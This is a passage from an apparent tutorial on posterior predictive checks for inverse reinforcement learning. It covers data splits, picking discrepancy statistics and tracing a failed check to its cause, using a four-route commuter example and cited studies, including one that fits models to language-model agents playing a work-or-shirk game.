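| It describes more trips by the same people | Random trips from each person |
| It describes people outside the sample | All the trips of some people |
| The reward also explains trips between other places | All the trips for some start–goal pairs |
| It will still hold later | The last block of time |

Splitting the trips by order can make even a feature check informative. Suppose again that the first 50 trips average 5.8 steps and the last 50 average 5.0. Random halves would have similar means, and the model would usually pass. If the analyst instead fits the model to the first 50 trips and checks it on the last 50, it predicts a mean of 5.8 steps, and the observed 5.0 has a z-score of −2.8. The variance ratio doesn't limit this check because the two halves come from different populations.

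Li and Huggins illustrate this with delays to 327,346 flights from New York in 2013. They fitted a regression on month, day of the week and distance, and checked the reciprocal of the average delay. The ordinary p-value was 0.13. The single-split p-value was 0.63 when they held out short stretches spread through the year, but below 0.001 when they held out the last half of the data. The model filled gaps within the year adequately but forecast poorly. An IRL model of commuters could similarly fit an ordinary week and fail after a new road opens.

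In a hierarchical model, splitting the data within people tests the choice rule, as replicating the same people does, and splitting between people tests the group distribution, as replicating new people does. Li and Huggins compared the two splits in simulations with eight observations per group. When the group means came from a skewed distribution instead of a normal one, holding out whole groups detected the fault best, and all the split checks did far better than the ordinary check. When the observations within groups varied more than the model allowed, the ordinary check did better than all the split checks, the best of which was splitting within groups.

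Holding out random trips is a poor way to test a claim about new drivers. If a driver has trips in both the training and held-out sets, a model with separate weights for each driver can learn that driver's habits from the first set and use them to predict the second. Holding out all of a driver's trips prevents this.

The analyst can also hold out each person in turn. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, note that this avoids using the same data to fit and check the model, but can take a lot of computation because the model must be refit for each person. They also describe a method that compares a group's parameter as estimated from its own data with the prediction from all the other groups. For a driver, this would compare two distributions for the same reward weights. A large difference would identify an unusual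 driver, but a statistic of the trips is better at showing what the driver does differently.

When the reward has a separate weight for each street, splitting by start–goal pair can leave some streets only in the held-out trips. The fitting set then contains no direct evidence about those streets' weights, so the predictions for them depend mostly on the prior, and we may learn little about the drivers from a failed check. The test is fairer if the held-out pairs have routes that share most of their streets with the fitting trips.

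## Run the check and trace a failure to its cause

A failed check shows that something in the model is wrong, but it rarely shows what. If drivers avoid a road more than the model predicts, the road might have a steep hill that the reward leaves out, the drivers might wrongly believe it is closed, or a barrier might be missing from the map. Choosing between these explanations usually requires another statistic for which they predict different values. It is also easier if the analyst planned the checks before looking at their results.

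### A working order

1. State what the model is for.
2. List the faults that would spoil that use.
3. Choose one statistic for each fault, and decide how large a gap would matter.
4. Calculate the R² of each statistic from simulated trips. Replace any statistic whose R² is close to 1.
5. Fix the list before computing any of the statistics on the real trips.
6. Simulate the replicated data sets and make the comparisons.
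7. Report each gap in ordinary units, together with its p-value.

Suppose a council wants to use the four-route model to forecast traffic on each route. Its plan might look like this:

| Suspected fault | Statistic | R² | Smallest gap that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers care about something besides length | River share minus road share | 0 | 0.10 |
| Drivers have different preferences | Difference between two drivers' mean lengths | 0 | 0.5 steps |
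| Drivers are still learning the routes | Late minus early mean length | 0 | 0.5 steps |
| Trip lengths vary too much or too little | Share of trips with 6 steps | 0.17 | 0.10 |

A statistic that an analyst picks after seeing the data can still point to a real failure of the model, but its p-value exaggerates the evidence because it doesn't account for the other mismatches the analyst might have noticed instead. Computing the same statistic on new or held-out trips can confirm the failure.

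Passing the check means little if there are too few trips to reliably reveal a gap that matters. With 100 trips, river minus road has a standard deviation of 0.067 under the model, so a 5% check would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 360 trips.

*Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) describes data analysis as a cycle of fitting, checking and improving models, in which seriously flawed models are unavoidable steps towards useful ones. The analyst should recalculate R² on each pass through the cycle, because adding a feature to the reward can make a good statistic useless.

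### Replicates, solver error and multiple checks

A thousand replicated data sets cannot measure a very small p-value. If none of them reaches the observed value, the true p-value could still be as high as 0.003, so the analyst should write "below 0.003" instead of zero.

Solving for policies takes most of the time, so simulating several data sets from each policy can make the check faster. This works well when R² is low, because R² is the share of the replicated variance that comes from differences between draws of θ. At an R² of 0.1, 100 policies with 10 data sets each estimate a p-value near 0.05 nearly as well as 1,000 policies with one data set each.

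More replicates do not reduce errors in the policies. Soft value iteration stops when its values change by less than some tolerance, and if it stops too early, all the simulated trips share the same bias. The analyst can test for this by solving for a few policies again with a much stricter tolerance and seeing how far the average T moves. A shift of a tenth of T's standard deviation across replicates would change a one-sided p-value from 0.05 to about 0.06, which is usually acceptable. The analyst can test the rest of the code by running the whole procedure on trips simulated from a known θ, since the model is correct for those trips and should usually pass.

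A correct model has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent checks at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of checks, which gives 0.005 here. Judging p-values against that threshold takes perhaps 10,000 replicates. The correction is also too strict when statistics overlap. In the four-route example, the shares of direct, long and 6-step trips contain the same evidence, so counting them as three tests needlessly makes every other check less sensitive.

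Using the largest z-score as a single statistic avoids this problem, as it did for the residuals on a map. The analyst should first subtract the part of each statistic that the features explain, so that all the z-scores are on the same scale.

### How large a misfit matters

With enough data, even a trivial misfit gives a tiny p-value. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* therefore sets a tolerance. In the study, 67 people and several groups of language-model agents played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a computer opponent chose whether to inspect. The fitted models describe how players learn about their opponent and do not infer a reward.

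For each group, the researchers drew 2,000 sets of parameters from the posterior and simulated one full data set from each. They subtracted the observed group average from every simulated average and counted how many differences were within ±0.05. They accepted the model on that statistic if more than 97.5% were, rejected it if fewer than 2.5% were, and otherwise left the question undecided. These are some of the results:

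| Group | Statistic | Observed | Simulated mean and 95% interval | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Share of rounds worked | 0.336 | 0.352 (0.34 to 0.36) | Yes |
| People | Share of rounds with a change of choice | 0.455 | 0.479 (0.47 to 0.49) | Yes |
| People | Average payoff, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.545 | 0.524 (0.51 to 0.53) | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Share of rounds with a change of choice | 0.531 | 0.426 (0.42 to 0.44) | No |
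| DeepSeek | Share of rounds worked | 0.014 | 0.662 (0.58 to 0.74) | No |

An ordinary check would reject the model of the human players, because the players' switch rate and payoff are both outside the simulated intervals. But the gaps are only about 0.02, and a researcher might reasonably accept them.

A single band does not suit every statistic, though. The DeepSeek agents changed their choice on 0.4% of rounds, so a model that predicted 5% would be within the band despite overestimating switching more than tenfold. The band is also wider than the statistically significant payoff gap of 0.043 between people and DeepSeek agents prompted to predict their opponent's move.

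Acceptance is impossible with too few trips. With 100 trips, the replicated share on the long route has a standard deviation of 0.040. Even if the observed share equalled the prediction, only about 79% of replications would be within ±0.05 of it, and the result would be "undecided". Reaching 97.5% would take about 330 trips. The council should choose each tolerance based on how it will use the forecast, then check that it has enough trips for that tolerance.

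### Predicting the next action and simulating freely

The DeepSeek result is surprising because the model that failed so badly had also predicted the agents' individual choices better than the other models did. It made those predictions from the real history of the game. An agent that had shirked on almost every round would probably shirk again, and the model predicted this correctly. In the simulation, the model had to continue from its own earlier choices, and its probability of working slowly drifted upwards.

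Small errors can accumulate in the same way on a road network. Suppose drivers stay on their intended route at 99% of junctions, and the model predicts 98%. This difference is hard to detect at any one junction, but over 50 junctions, about 61% of real drivers never leave the route, compared with 36% of simulated ones.

A model can even predict most choices correctly without capturing what the person is doing. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives the example of a model that repeats the previous choice with some probability. Suppose a driver chooses each morning between two roads, one of which is congested. The congestion moves to the other road every 20 days, and the driver switches one day later. A model that repeats yesterday's choice with probability 0.95 predicts correctly on 95% of days. Its simulated drivers also switch on 5% of days, but at random times, so they take the clear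 road only half the time, while the real driver takes it 95% of the time.

This distinction is central to a dispute about Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. *Centaur* (2024) reports free-running simulations of three experiments. In one, simulated participants used the same range of learning strategies as people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* also covers three tasks and agrees that Centaur predicts choices well, but finds that its simulated behaviour differs systematically from human behaviour. Whether such a model passes a check could easily depend on the task and the statistic.

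A posterior predictive check of whole trips requires free-running simulation. Predictions from the real history can then help find where an error starts. If the model predicts the wrong exits for real drivers who reached a junction, the fault probably concerns that junction. If it predicts well at every junction but its simulated trips are wrong, small errors may be accumulating, or the simulation may be reaching places where real drivers never go and the data provide little information about the reward.

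### From a failure to its possible causes

The reward is only one part of an IRL model. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, separate it from other influences on behaviour, including mistaken beliefs about how the environment works, randomness in choosing actions, and limits on how much information a person can process. They point out that behaviour alone cannot determine all of these, so the analyst has to fix some by assumption and estimate the rest.

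The table pairs causes that can produce the same failure with a statistic that separates them.

| Failure | Rival causes | Statistic that separates them | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People avoid a place more than predicted | Missing feature or false belief | Visits before and after people receive correct information | Avoidance that continues suggests a missing feature |
| Trip lengths vary too much | Mixed preferences or wrong noise level | Variance of length within each person | If each person is consistent, preferences differ |
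| People take routes with high costs later on | Short-sighted planning or missing feature | Response to the same cost when it is near and when it is far away | A response only to near costs suggests short-sightedness |
| People cross an unreliable bridge too often | False belief or wrong noise level | Choices at junctions where every outcome is certain | Misfit there too suggests the wrong noise level |
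| The same recorded state leads to different actions | Missing information or random choice | Agreement between repeated choices within a trip | Agreement suggests missing information |
| The same recorded state leads to different actions | Missing information or mixed preferences | Variance between people in how often they take each action | A large variance suggests mixed preferences |
| The next move depends on the previous one | Memory or mixed preferences | The same dependence, calculated within each person | Dependence that remains suggests memory |
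| The next move depends on the previous one | Memory or missing information | The same dependence after a diversion forced the earlier move | Dependence that remains suggests memory |

These readings are only suggestive, and several causes may operate at once. It helps to check the assumed transition probabilities against recorded outcomes first. If the bridge closes half the time, as the model assumes, but more drivers cross it than the model predicts, the drivers' beliefs are a more plausible explanation than an error in the analyst's map.

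In a maximum-entropy model, a uniformly wrong noise level cannot cause a failure by itself. A θ of −0.31 could mean that drivers strongly dislike extra steps but choose very randomly, or that they mildly dislike them and choose more reliably, and the probabilities are the same in both cases. Noise causes misfit when it varies, for instance if some drivers choose more randomly than others or everyone chooses more randomly at confusing junctions.

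Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example of missing information. Doctors prescribe Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

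The two statistics in the table would help here. If the choices were random, a patient who received A at one visit would have a 25% chance of receiving it at the next. If the choices depended on blood pressure, a patient whose blood pressure stayed low would keep receiving A. If a quarter of doctors preferred A and always gave it, while the rest never did, the share of patients given A would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 across doctors. If all doctors followed the same rule and saw 20 patients each, it would be only about 0.10.

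Benac and colleagues measure how much missing information it would take to make the choices look nearly optimal. They fit an ordinary reward, freeze it, then find the smallest adjustment for each patient that explains the remaining choices. An analyst could use the average size of these adjustments as a discrepancy statistic, but would need to compute them for the replicated data sets too, because random choices also require some adjustment. Their size alone cannot show that information is missing, because the method assumes that the doctors are experts acting almost optimally.

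*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of wrong planner that IRL researchers have modelled, including short-sightedness, sensitivity to risk, and random errors that carry over from one action to the next. Errors that carry over would look like memory or missing information in the table, so an analyst who suspects them should test how quickly the errors fade.

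### Refitting the four-route example

The pooled four-route model predicted too many 6-step trips and missed the large difference between drivers A and B. Both failures suggest that preferences vary between drivers, so the analyst refits the model with a separate length weight for each driver.

| | Direct | River | Road | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A, observed | 45 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Driver A, separate length weight | 45.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
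| Driver B, observed | 5 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Driver B, separate length weight | 6.1 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 21.1 |
| Driver B, with a river feature added | 3 | 27 | 2 | 18 |

Using separate weights fixes the spread in trip length. The model now predicts 27.5 trips of 6 steps, and the drivers made 30. The corrected z-score is 0.8, compared with −3.41 for the pooled model.

Driver B's route choices still fail the check. The model predicts equal use of the river and the road, but B took the river 25 times and never the road, a z-score of 5.2. No length weight can fix this, because the routes are equally long. A missing feature is the most likely cause, although B might believe that the road is closed. The analyst could tell B that it is open and see whether B's choices change.

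B's new length weight is also suspicious. It is +0.31 per step, compared with −1.47 for driver A, which implies that B enjoys longer trips for their own sake.

In the layout with two successive junctions, the long route takes both detours, so it also follows the river. The analyst therefore adds a river feature that applies to both the river route and the long route. The last row of the table shows the new fit for B. Omitting the river feature had reversed the sign of the length weight, which now falls to −0.20. B therefore dislikes extra steps, but following the river is worth about 13 of them.

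River minus road can no longer test the model, because the fit matches its observed value of 25 exactly. The fit leaves only the number of trips with both detours to test. B took both on 20 trips, and the model predicted 18. If the analyst holds the total number of each detour fixed, the chance of this many is 0.07. The model passes, but with two weights and only four routes it had little room to fail. The analyst also chose the river feature after seeing B's trips, so new trips would be a fairer test.

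Differences between drivers also explain most of the apparent memory in the pooled data. Swapping the second halves of trips only between trips by the same driver raises the average number of trips with both detours from 10.6 to 18.1, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The observed number is 20, so the z-score falls from 4.5 to 1.7.

### Why a passing model can have the wrong reward

Perhaps the direct route and the road both go through the town centre, and Driver B dislikes the centre rather than liking the river. A reward with a penalty for the town centre would then give the four routes the same probabilities as a reward with a bonus for the river. The two rewards would therefore have the same p-value for every statistic of these trips, and no number of further trips on the same roads would distinguish them.

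The two rewards make different predictions in a changed environment. Suppose the council opens a 6-step bypass that avoids both the river and the town centre. The model predicts that B will use the bypass on about 2 of the next 50 trips if B likes the river, and on about 18 if B dislikes the town centre.

To run this check, the analyst keeps the posterior from the old trips, solves for policies on the new map, and simulates without refitting. Even mean length can be informative here, because the new trips did not influence the fit and the new choices differ from the old ones. The analyst should make sure B knows about the bypass, because otherwise a failure could come from B's beliefs instead of the reward.

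Changing the environment cannot resolve every ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves but not how well the person plans. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour under some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

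A less artificial case is a planner that favors low-reward actions over high-reward ones. In the four-route example, drivers with a θ of −0.31, who dislike length and tend to choose high-reward routes, behave exactly like drivers with a θ of +0.31, who like length and tend to choose low-reward routes. This is true on every possible map, so no posterior predictive check can distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the perverse drivers, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to a computer program. The planner that ignores the reward is among the simplest explanations of all. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people's rewards or planning that do not come from the observed behaviour. Nearly every IRL analyst assumes that people tend to choose what they like. This assumption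 is sensible, but the check does not test it.

Less extreme mistakes about the planner also matter. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. For example, an analyst who assumes softmax choices can count on recovering the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best actions most often. A posterior predictive check will not reveal the mistake if an incorrect reward compensates for it. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a proof by Hong and colleagues that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward's parameters. An error that small could be undetectable in any realistic number of trips.

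None of these results makes a failed model acceptable. The original four-route model combined a reward based on length with a softmax planner, and no value of θ makes 28 trips by the river and 2 by the road likely. Someone could keep the same reward and propose a planner that drifts towards rivers without being rewarded for it, but that would be a new model, and the analyst can check its predictions too. A failed check rules out a particular combination of reward, planner and dynamics, along with its perverse twin, but doesn't show which part is at fault.

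Observing people when their reward is known can help test the planner separately. Schwarzer and colleagues cite several studies that used such tasks to estimate how randomly people act or what they believe about their environment. On some trips, the council could pay driver B enough per minute saved to outweigh any preference for scenery, and see how often B picks the fastest route. The analyst could then fit the planner to those trips, hold it fixed, and infer the reward from B's ordinary trips, as long as B plans both kinds of trip the same way.
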